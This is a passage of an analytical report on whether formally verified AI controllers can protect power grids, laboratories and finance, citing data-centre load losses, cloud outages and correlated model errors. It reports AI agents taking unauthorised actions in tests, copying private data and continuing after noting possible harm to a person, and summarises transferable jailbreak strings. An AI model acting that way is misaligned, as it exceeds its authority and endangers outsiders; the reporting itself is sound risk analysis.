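Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can obtain strong proofs about physical events in the near future. A proof applies to symbols that model the world, and he thinks those models will remain rough approximations. Many of the dangers people most want to exclude also involve human bodies and minds, which are especially hard to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions. He expects AI to help with these problems only once it is far more capable than human experts, which would be too late.

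Dickson also uses a Mars landing as an example. Engineers verified software for the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. The verification guaranteed against certain internal errors, but it did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed and cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

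A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that he had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the one actually made. The commenter argued that one could make a DNA synthesiser safer by proving that it cannot produce certain known pathogens, without simulating the effect of every possible sequence on a human body. Other advocates reply that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, and that they already have well-tested models of materials, circuits and machines. Dickson also describes the aim as a failure rate of zero, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues accept an upper limit on the probability of failure.

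The strength of Dickson's objection therefore depends on the niche and the specification. The objection is strong if the specification for a laboratory is that nothing it makes will ever harm anyone. It is weak if the specification is only that a machine refuses every sequence on a list, though a proof of that would not stop a dangerous sequence missing from the list. For grid frequency, engineers have a good model and can measure most of the inputs it needs. They mainly struggle to know how large a disturbance customers and neighbouring companies might cause.

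Critics and advocates disagree less about verifying software itself. Dickson expects such proofs to be valuable as AI comes to run power plants and water treatment works. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks using only such software, instead of generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive. Using verified software only in niches avoids much of that disadvantage.

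Dickson's final objection applies to every niche. Even a correct proof about a machine is useless if the real machine differs from the one in the proof, so he expects guarantees about physical systems to require intensive and continuous inspection. The faulty protection settings on Iberian generators support him, because somebody would have had to go and check them.

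## How unverified AI in neighbouring systems can reach a verified one

A controller that behaves exactly as its proof specifies still takes in forecasts, serves customers and runs beside software that nobody has verified. Unverified AI can affect it through data, electricity demand, suppliers' software and agents that act over networks. A niche can also fail when risky work moves from a verified site to an unverified one.

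The evidence for these routes is uneven. Data centres have repeatedly disturbed a power grid by disconnecting at the same time, although no AI model decided to disconnect them. AI agents have entered outside organisations' systems without permission, but the published reports describe no interruption to power, water or telephone service. Harm through data, software or displacement is plausible, but the argument for it relies on inference and on failures that did not involve AI.

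### How much AI these sectors use today

Grid companies use AI far more for advice than for control. Verdantix's market research report *Market Insight* describes growing use in forecasting, planning and equipment monitoring, but says security, regulatory and operational risks limit its use in real-time autonomous control. Latitude Media's *The promise and peril of AI for the grid* reports that control-room optimisation is only beginning and that the industry lacks standards and controls for AI.

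Language models have reached control rooms as assistants. In April 2026, EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, was offering a tool for public testing that lets operators ask plain-English questions about alarms and helps them find the urgent ones. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), an American government laboratory, has built a similar tool, which Choi, in *Control Room of the Future*, presents as a way to assist operators. It runs on the grid company's own computers. One reason, according to NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), was that security rules for the North American grid did not then allow cloud services. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a 2026 conference panel where California's grid operator and others discussed their field experience.

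There is less evidence on telecoms and water. Telecoms companies use machine learning to predict faults, plan capacity and switch off radio equipment at quiet times, and some are testing language-model agents in network operations. Water companies use it mainly to forecast demand, find leaks and schedule pumps. Most of these models are unverified, but they are specialised for one job rather than general-purpose. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries advised operators of industrial control systems against using language models for safety decisions.

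Laboratories have given general-purpose AI more freedom, at least in demonstrations. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, where customers send instructions over the internet and robots do most of the work. The robots tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making proteins. This was a single project, so it doesn't show how common such uses are.

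A niche's suppliers and customers may be less cautious than its operator. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which almost a quarter of companies said they used AI agents at least moderately. Only one in five had a mature way of governing them. Deloitte surveyed companies that already used AI, so the share using agents is probably lower among all companies.

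### Data from unverified models

The verification of a controller depends on assumptions about its inputs, for example that demand will be within 3 percent of the forecast. The GridWise Alliance, an American industry group, counts load forecasting and dispatch decisions among the areas where AI is starting to deliver measurable value. Engineers can test a forecasting model on past data, but this shows only how often it would have met the limit. A model that stays within 3 percent in 99.9 percent of hours breaks the assumption in about nine hours a year. Those hours may also cluster during weather unlike any in the model's training data.

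On a grid with 30 GW of demand, a 3 percent error is 0.9 GW. If the controller keeps that much in reserve for forecast errors and demand turns out 6 percent above the forecast, the grid is 0.9 GW short. The controller can detect the error by comparing the forecast with actual demand during the day, but this helps only if spare power stations can start in time. A station that takes four hours to start can't cover a shortfall detected one hour ahead.

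Sensor readings are easier to check because physical laws connect them. If two lines bring 60 and 30 megawatts into a substation, about 90 must leave it, so a reading of 70 reveals an error somewhere. Grid operators apply this kind of check to the whole network with a program called a state estimator. But the check finds only readings that disagree with one another. An AI model that fills in missing measurements using mistaken assumptions about the grid can produce numbers that balance but are still wrong.

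AI advice can also affect the controller through a person. Suppose a proof assumes that an operator will respond to a critical alarm within ten minutes, and an AI assistant places that alarm far down its list. The operator then responds too late, even though every measurement is correct. The controller can detect the delay with a timer, but it then needs a safe action that doesn't depend on the operator.

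The blackout of August 2003 in the United States and Canada shows how much damage missing information can do. According to the official investigation, alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working shortly after 14:14, and the operators didn't know. The regional coordinator's state estimator was also out of action for much of the afternoon, partly because it lacked data about one line and partly because an engineer forgot to turn its automatic mode back on. The uncontrolled cascade began at about 16:05. No AI was involved, but AI tools now supply the same kinds of information to similar control rooms. Published descriptions of these tools, which come mainly from developers and industry groups, record no outage caused by bad AI data.

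### Load that disappears all at once

The best evidence comes from a July 2024 event in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest concentrations of data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids, reconstructs the event in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

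At about 19:00 on 10 July, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another brief drop in voltage. The voltage dropped six times in 82 seconds, for 42 to 66 milliseconds each time, to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. The grid's protection worked as designed.

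Data centres switch to batteries during a voltage drop, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also count the drops, and typically move the whole site to backup power after three within a minute, until staff reconnect it by hand. In this case, the third drop came about 16 seconds after the first, and roughly 1,260 megawatts of demand immediately left the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres that their own equipment had disconnected.

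A different setting would probably have prevented most of the loss. By NERC's timings, no sixty-second period contained more than four voltage drops, so a site with a limit of five would not have reached it.

With less demand, the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to return to normal. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitors, which raise voltage. NERC did not consider either change dangerous, but it found that planners had not historically allowed for losing this much demand at once.

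The grid controller's contract assumes a limit on sudden imbalances, and that assumption failed. A controller would notice the rise in frequency almost immediately, but it could not have predicted the rise from its own measurements, because the relevant settings were inside its customers' buildings. Even after such events, Dominion, the local power company, struggled to work out what individual sites had done. In slides for NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026), Dominion reported that measurements at its substations were not detailed enough, so it had installed meters where 51 data centres connect to the grid. The meters showed that some sites stayed connected throughout a fault, however close they were to it, and that sites belonging to the same company could respond differently.

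The losses have since grown:

| Date | Load lost | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | About 1,500 MW | Most left at the third voltage drop and returned hours later |
| 17 February 2025 | About 1,500 MW by PJM's figures | Probably the event for which NERC later gave 1,800 MW |
| February 2025, a separate event | 428 MW | Also followed a disturbance on the grid |
| 22 July 2026 | About 3,800 MW | Left in two waves |

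PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, provides the figures for 2026 and its own estimate for 17 February 2025. NERC's two figures for February 2025 come from Utility Dive's description of NERC's annual reliability report. The American Public Power Association adds that two losses of data-centre load exceeded 1,000 megawatts in 2025 and many more exceeded 100 megawatts.

The July 2026 event was a small cascade. A mechanical failure disconnected a 230-kilovolt line at 7:56 a.m., and 2,970 megawatts of data-centre load switched to backup power. The resulting high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Each megawatt in the first wave led to about 0.37 in the second, which is below the sandpile model's borderline of one, and the cascade died out. The ratio could be higher where more sensitive sites share a region. The two waves add up to more than the net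 loss, perhaps because some load had already returned.

PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; the rules allow thirty. The loss was under 4 percent of PJM's load, and PJM belongs to a much larger interconnected grid. A small grid like the 30 GW example could have absorbed the 2024 loss of 1.5 GW but not the 2026 loss of 3.8 GW. With a one-second delay, losing 1.5 GW would move its frequency by 0.31 Hz, while losing 3.8 GW would move it by about 0.79 Hz, well past the proven limit of 0.5 Hz.

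Engineers disagree about why the data centres disconnected. After the 2026 event, the chair of PJM's operating committee said they were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services but was giving his own views, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the 2024 loss had a different cause. He says nobody had coordinated the grid's reconnection attempts with the data centres' counters, although each was reasonable on its own, and that companies had copied the same designs from site to site, so the sites disconnected together. The timings from 2024 support him. The second wave in 2026 looks more like a sensitivity problem, since high voltage triggered it directly.

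Fixed protection settings, not AI, disconnected the data centres, many of which also do ordinary computing. These events show that unverified neighbouring systems can violate a grid controller's assumptions through changes in load alone. So far, AI has contributed by making those neighbours much larger. PJM (2026) reports that it already serves about 10 GW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. If 38 percent of 40 GW disconnected together, the loss would be about 15 GW. This example is deliberately severe, since a single fault would not normally affect sites across all 13 states.

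AI training can disturb demand more directly. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so a site's power consumption can rise and fall repeatedly within seconds. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes both sudden load reductions and significant oscillations that leave "little or no room for real-time responses". A proof that assumes one disturbance at a time may not cover a series of swings, which can reinforce one another if they match one of the grid's natural frequencies.

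AI that manages household devices could have a similar effect. If a service instructed 500,000 car chargers of 7 kW each to start when the price fell, demand would jump by 3.5 GW. This example is plausible but hypothetical, and ordinary timers could also cause such a jump. The risk from AI is greater when many customers use the same model, because their devices may all respond to the same signal.

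Regulators began with voluntary measures. NERC issued a first alert in September 2025 and a stronger one on 4 May 2026. In a notice before the second alert, NERC (2026) wrote that planning studies had not predicted the load losses. The second alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions, including collecting data centres' backup-power settings, studying what happens if many sites disconnect together, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication with the sites. NERC found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these risks, but it could only require them to reply, and they faced no penalty for ignoring the recommended actions.

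Binding rules are now being introduced. On 1 August 2026, Texas began requiring large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances. Earlier events there had mostly involved cryptocurrency mines, which NERC (2026) examined in a separate review. On 16 July, six days before the largest loss in Virginia, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit a first set of mandatory standards by the end of 2026. PJM expected those standards to leave out requirements to stay connected, which would follow in 2027. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM both submitted proposals to FERC in November. PJM's proposal would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more and give existing sites about a year to comply.

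### Software and settings from suppliers

A data centre's effect on the grid can change without any new equipment. At the NERC conference, the manufacturer Schneider Electric presented a software update for its backup power supplies. A unit running the old software waits one second after a deep voltage drop for the grid to stabilise, then takes about ten seconds to return its load. With the new software, it can return to 90 percent of its load within 0.3 seconds after a short interruption. The update helps the grid, but it also means that a supplier's programmers can change how thousands of megawatts of load behave.

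Proofs about a controller assume that the surrounding software and the settings of nearby equipment stay as the engineers modelled them. General-purpose AI that writes or edits this software can break that assumption with a mistake too small for a reviewer to notice. Suppose a site is meant to disconnect if voltage stays below 85 percent of normal for 30 seconds. The voltage drops in July 2024 each lasted less than a tenth of a second, so the site would have stayed connected. If an AI coding tool had entered 30 milliseconds instead, the site would have disconnected at the first drop.

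A grid operator can detect changes to its own verified program by comparing the program's digital fingerprint with that of the approved version. Settings in someone else's building are much harder to check. In its May 2026 alert, NERC asked planners to reassess a site when its settings or equipment change, or when its use changes, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. They can do this only if they hear about the change. A test at the site would reveal a wrong setting, but the result would hold only until the next update.

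AI is already part of this supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, from CSDET, a research centre at Idaho National Laboratory, examines how vendors are adding AI to the systems that monitor and control grids. Choi's slides on the NLR alarm tool advertise coding by a local AI model. AI can also make suppliers' software safer. Kumari writes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that some infrastructure providers have used an Anthropic model to find and fix flaws.

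Jackson cites news reports of AI agents deleting companies' code, and wrong settings can weaken a grid, as they did in Iberia. None of these accounts describes AI-written software or settings disrupting a grid. Such a disruption is plausible and would be hard to trace, because an investigator who found a wrong number in a settings file might have no record of whether a person or an AI model had put it there.

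### Agents acting over networks

In 2026, official bodies and AI companies established that AI agents can reach other organisations' systems without authorisation. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in August that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions during its tests (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches*, 2026). Both companies later acknowledged that incidents had gone further than they first reported (Kobie, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, 2026). Some agents copied private data or changed systems belonging to outsiders. In one test, a model continued even after its output stated that it might harm a real person.

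Most of these incidents happened in testing or training, and in at least one case Anthropic had turned off safeguards that it uses in its public products. The incidents therefore do not show how often ordinary customers' agents would do the same. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that industry critics attribute many of the incidents to the companies' own security lapses. Whether the agent or its developer was at fault makes little difference to a neighbouring power company.

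An agent of this kind can break the assumption that only authorised people and programs send commands to the verified system. It can also make a rare error in the world model much more likely to matter. If the model is wrong about one situation in a million, random faults may never produce that situation, but an agent that keeps trying different actions might. The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound of Dalrymple and colleagues would still hold if ε covered the agent's behaviour, but engineers could not estimate that ε from records of ordinary equipment failures.

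A verified controller can reject any command that would violate its specification, whoever sends it. This is a substantial protection that an ordinary controller may lack. But it doesn't stop a harmful command that the specification allows, such as one to cut power to a water works. If the command comes from an account with the right permissions, the controller has no obvious basis for rejecting it.

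People may also be slow to notice incidents involving AI agents. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report, counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's public list by mid-October. Most took place in May or June, but OpenAI identified or published them months later. Some of the affected organisations may have relied on false assumptions throughout that time. Companies that deploy agents without publishing such lists could take even longer to notice incidents.

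Jackson, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, expects more incidents of this kind. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because nobody can foresee every way small failures will combine. AI agents add speed and unpredictable behaviour to such systems. But Jackson's scenarios mostly involve losses of millions or billions of dollars, well short of a national catastrophe. His argument is a good reason to expect frequent tests of a niche's boundary, but it is weaker evidence of how many agents would get through a boundary that engineers had designed to keep them out.

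### Displacement: the work moves elsewhere

A verified laboratory can work perfectly and still fail to prevent the harm that justified verifying it. Suppose regulators require every high-containment laboratory to use a verified AI system that refuses certain dangerous experiments. Without any failure spreading from one system to another, a customer who wants one of those experiments done could go to a laboratory outside the rules, send instructions to a cloud laboratory abroad, or order DNA from a supplier with weaker checks.

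Displacement breaks the regulators' assumption that the dangerous work can happen only inside the niche. It doesn't break any assumption in the controller's proof, because the proof covers only what happens in that laboratory. The verified system can't detect displacement. It either records that it refused a request or never receives the request, and it has no information about what the customer does next.

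The number of alternatives matters as much as the quality of each check. If a supplier refuses a dangerous order with probability r, and a customer tries n suppliers that decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is:

rⁿ

If r is 95 percent, each supplier accepts the order 5 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten suppliers accepts it is about 40 percent. Making one of the ten perfect lowers that chance only to about 37 percent. The actual protection is weaker than the formula implies if the customer can tell which suppliers are careless, and stronger if suppliers share information about refused orders.

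DNA suppliers provide the closest real evidence. Many belong to an industry group whose members screen customers and orders, but others do not, and screening is voluntary in many countries. In 2024, MIT researchers described an FBI-approved test in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus that screening should have caught. The pieces were harmless by themselves. The test shows that a buyer refused by one supplier would have had many others to choose from, but not that stricter AI rules would send buyers to them, because verification rules like those proposed here do not yet exist.

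Microsoft researchers and others reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of known toxic proteins. Developers then updated the tools, and on average the improved versions caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Suppliers that don't install such updates become easier to get past than those that do, even if they once met the same standard.

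The risk of displacement differs greatly between niches. A household in Lisbon that dislikes the rules for its grid's controller cannot switch to another national grid, so verified grid control is hard to avoid. An experiment, a payment or a computing task can move to another provider or country much more easily. Restricting individual laboratories therefore does little unless similar restrictions apply wherever customers could take the same work.

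## Shared models, clouds and suppliers as a common cause of failure

A common-cause failure can disable systems that are not connected to each other. A hospital and an airline that run the same faulty software can both lose their computers on the same morning, and barriers between the two would not prevent this.

### The beta-factor model

Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the nuclear industry led the work on this problem because a shared cause can cancel the benefit of having several safety systems. The simplest method, the beta-factor model, attributes a share β of each unit's failures to causes common to all the units and the rest to causes particular to that unit. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a guide by a maker of reliability software, lists vibration, temperature, miscalibration and poor maintenance as typical shared causes. PTC's *Beta Factor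 Model* notes that the model assumes a shared cause makes every unit fail at once.

If each of n units fails with probability p in a year, the chance that all of them fail is about:

βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

With p at 0.01, this gives:

| Number of sites | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if β is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
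| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

If one failure in twenty has a shared cause (β = 0.05), the risk that all five sites fail rises from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 2,000. Adding sites beyond the second barely reduces this risk. Reducing β to 0.01 would cut it to about 1 in 10,000, which is lower than any number of extra sites could achieve. The gap between independent and shared failures is even wider than these figures suggest, because the independent figures include sites failing at different times in the year, while a shared cause hits every site at once.

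β is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare, so engineers have few records of them, and even fewer for software. The model also assumes that a shared flaw disables every site, whereas a real one might disable three out of five. More detailed models give a separate probability to each number of simultaneous failures, but they need still more data. For software bugs, β can be close to 1, because if five sites run identical copies of a program and receive the same input, an error that stops one will usually stop them all.

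### One faulty file on 8.5 million computers

The American security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent a configuration file to Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, but computers that loaded it crashed, restarted and crashed again.

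The file required 21 inputs, but Falcon, the program on each computer, supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the last one, it read memory outside its own data. Because Falcon runs at the core of Windows, the error stopped the whole computer. CrowdStrike's program for checking such files approved this one because it was built on the wrong assumption that all 21 inputs would be available. SecurityWeek reports that CrowdStrike's analysis also listed the lack of a specific test as a cause.

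Microsoft estimated that the file affected about 8.5 million devices, which TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* puts at under 1 percent of Windows machines. The harm was disproportionate because many of the devices belonged to hospitals, airlines and other large organisations. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they do not use that file. Windows machines were also unaffected if they were switched off until CrowdStrike withdrew the file, 78 minutes after releasing it.

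Withdrawing the file did not restore computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

### Three cloud outages

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had a long outage at its data centres in northern Virginia in October 2025. It began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. AWS ran three copies of the program that updates DynamoDB's internet addresses, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. One copy fell behind and applied an old list of addresses just as another was deleting old lists, which left DynamoDB with no address. The extra copies protected against broken equipment, but they all had the same design flaw.

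InfoQ (2025) reports that the fault also prevented customers from starting new virtual servers. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). The times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) show that DynamoDB's errors lasted less than three hours and the whole disruption fourteen and a half. The disruption lasted longer partly because other AWS systems had to work through a backlog. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, as did most applications in other AWS regions, unless they used services in Virginia.

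On 20 October 2026, Google Cloud had what it called a "power event" in one of its three London zones, groups of equipment designed to fail separately. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that the outage lasted roughly eight hours. For several hours, customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card, withdraw cash or transfer money. Some Lloyds and HSBC customers could not log in, and courts across England and Wales had trouble with their video system for remote hearings.

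Google's sites in Paris and Frankfurt had no reported problems, according to Enikos.gr's *«Έπεσε» το Google Cloud*, and Google advised customers to move their work to another zone or region if they could. A customer could do this quickly only if it already had its data and enough capacity elsewhere. Some may not have known what their backups ran on. The head of the payments company DECTA UK asked how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one.

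Microsoft's business email service, Exchange Online, failed on 12 November 2026. Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026) reports that a routine capacity upgrade set off a cascade of server failures, which disrupted businesses, hospitals, courts and airlines in at least 74 countries. According to Barik's *Microsoft global outage*, several servers became unavailable, which put more load on the rest, and some that engineers restarted stopped again once traffic returned. This process is much like the one in İrsoy and Yağan's overload models.

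Services that could work without email were disrupted much less. The airlines IndiGo and Air India had trouble with email but kept flying, and calls on Microsoft Teams largely continued. User reports of problems rose far less for GitHub, LinkedIn and Xbox, which Microsoft also owns, according to figures from the outage tracker Downdetector in Enikos.gr's *Microsoft* (2026). Realitatea Financiară's *Microsoft își cere scuze pentru pana globală* (2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out both an attack and an AI error, and cites an estimate of almost $7 billion in economic losses.

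A second site in Paris would have protected a company from Google's failure but not from Microsoft's, because Microsoft's overload spread across regions. An operator choosing a backup therefore has to decide which component's failure it wants protection from, since distance, a different supplier and different software protect against different failures.

The best count of such failures comes from the EU, where financial firms must report major technology incidents. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026) gives a total of 3,383 for 2025, of which about 29 percent began with an outside supplier. Two-thirds of the total caused little or no disruption. But each firm reports separately, so one shared failure can produce many reports, as the Iberian blackout and an outage of the eurozone's central payment services both did. A few events could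 therefore still have caused most of the harm.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Using a different AI model from one's neighbours should reduce β, but how much depends on whether the models fail on the same problems. Knight and Leveson (1986) studied this question for ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification. In a million tests, two or more versions failed together 1,255 times, far more than if the failures had been independent, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

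Language models may have even more in common, because their developers train them on overlapping collections of text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did the more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

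Suppose a bank uses one model to spot fraudulent payments and a second to check the first, and each misses 10 percent of them. If their errors are independent, 1 percent of fraudulent payments get past both. If the second model misses half of what the first misses, 5 percent get past both.

The experiments used test questions, so they do not show how often two models would fail together inside real institutions, which give them different data and instructions. Their main lesson is that a buyer cannot assume errors are independent just because the models come from two suppliers. To check, the buyer would have to run both models on the same cases and count how often both fail.

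Attackers can also exploit similarities between models. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used freely available models to find strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety training, then tried the strings on commercial models. At best, the strings worked in 87.9 percent of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 53.6 percent on GPT-4, but only 2.1 percent on Claude 2. Those models are now obsolete, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the wide range suggests that using a different supplier can sometimes give substantial protection against a shared attack.

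Relying on one model can do harm even when nothing breaks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed companies that hire from the same pool of applicants. A shared ranking algorithm may be more accurate than each company's own judgement, so each has a reason to adopt it. If they all do, an applicant whom the algorithm underrates gets no independent second look, and the companies can end up with worse employees overall. This result is mathematical and doesn't measure how often this happens.

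A shared model can also become unavailable for legal reasons. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that in June 2026 Anthropic was negotiating with the American government over how to bring two of its models, Mythos and Fable, back online after the Commerce Department imposed export controls. A power company and a bank that both relied on one of those models would have lost it at the same time, even though neither had a technical fault. A model from another supplier would help then, even if it made very similar errors.

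### Finance: similar decisions and shared suppliers

Shared models pose an additional risk in finance, because firms trade in the same markets and each sale affects the prices others face. Suppose 100 funds hold the same share, its price falls by 2 percent, and each fund that sells lowers it by another 0.1 percent. If 10 funds respond by selling, the price falls another 1 percent. If 80 sell because their models respond the same way, it falls another 8 percent, which may prompt the rest to sell too.

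Something similar happened without modern AI in August 2007, when American hedge funds that traded by computer lost heavily within a few days while the wider stock market stayed fairly calm. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) suggested that at least one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, which lowered the value of the same shares in funds with similar strategies, and that those funds then sold too.

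The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from major economies, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that widely used models and data sources could lead firms to trade, lend and set prices in more similar ways. It also warned that firms depend on a small number of suppliers for chips, cloud services and pre-trained models. It had little evidence for either danger, and said that authorities had too little data on how firms use AI and should collect more.

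The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that the share of algorithmic-trading patent applications with AI content had risen from 19 percent in 2017 to more than half in every year since 2020. Investment funds that used AI replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas other actively managed share funds took more than a year. The AI funds also traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which the IMF took as a sign that they might sell together. This is weak evidence of herding, because only a few such funds existed and a fund can trade more in a crisis without copying others.

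The Bank of England raised the same two concerns in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). Firms with similar models could take similar positions and then sell at the same time under stress, and many firms could lose an important service at once if one AI supplier failed. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 75 percent of British financial firms said they already used AI. Outside suppliers provided a third of the uses, up from 17 percent two years earlier. The three most common model providers made up 44 percent of all the model providers that firms named, and the three most common cloud providers made up 73 percent of the cloud providers named. Only 2 percent of uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

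The survey is better evidence for dependence on shared suppliers than for herding. A bank that uses AI only for advice still loses that advice when the supplier fails, but its staff can decide not to sell when the model recommends it. The risk of herding would grow if firms gave models more authority to trade, or if staff almost always followed the advice.

One experiment also provides evidence against the herding concern. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated a laboratory trading experiment with language models in place of people. They report that the models relied more on private information than human traders had and were less likely to follow the crowd, and they suggest that AI advice could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles. However, when they explicitly told the models to maximise profit, the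 models could follow the crowd where doing so was profitable. The experiment also gave each trader its own information, so it did not test the case that worries regulators most, in which many firms feed the same data into the same model.

Shared payment systems are a more immediate concern than herding. According to Mueller, banks warned the US Treasury that advanced AI models could leave Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, open to attack. In the first quarter of 2026, Fedwire carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion. Private alternatives could not handle all of that traffic. Even a bank with its own verified software would be unable to send many of its payments if Fedwire stopped.

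### Extending oversight to suppliers

Financial regulators used to supervise technology suppliers mainly through the banks that bought from them. The EU and Britain now let regulators directly oversee suppliers whose failure could harm the whole sector. The EU does this under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), its criteria for designating a supplier include the supplier's systemic importance, its part in essential financial activities and whether customers could find an alternative. In Britain, the Treasury designates suppliers as critical third parties, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them.

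| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in force since | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| First designations | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Main powers over suppliers | Request information, investigate, inspect, recommend changes; fines in specified circumstances | Gather information, assess resilience, make and enforce rules |
| Specialist AI developers designated | None | None |

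Britain first designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury then added five firms that provide market data, investment technology and payment services, as The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports. One of them, Form3, runs its payment service on several clouds so that payments continue if one cloud fails. The banks that rely on Form3 for this protection all depend on Form3 itself.

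No specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is on either list. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, said AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reports that a British parliamentary committee said that, as financial companies use more AI, the government might need to designate specific AI firms. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to AI models, so their designation may bring some models under oversight, though in Britain this depends on whether regulators consider the particular service systemic.

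Until then, regulators mostly reach AI developers through their customers. On 31 July 2026 the EU's financial supervisors set out how banks and insurers should manage risks from frontier AI. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) explains that the statement places no new legal duties on AI suppliers, though customers may write its demands into their contracts. A bank with a small contract may have little power to insist on such terms, and it may not know which model a software supplier uses.

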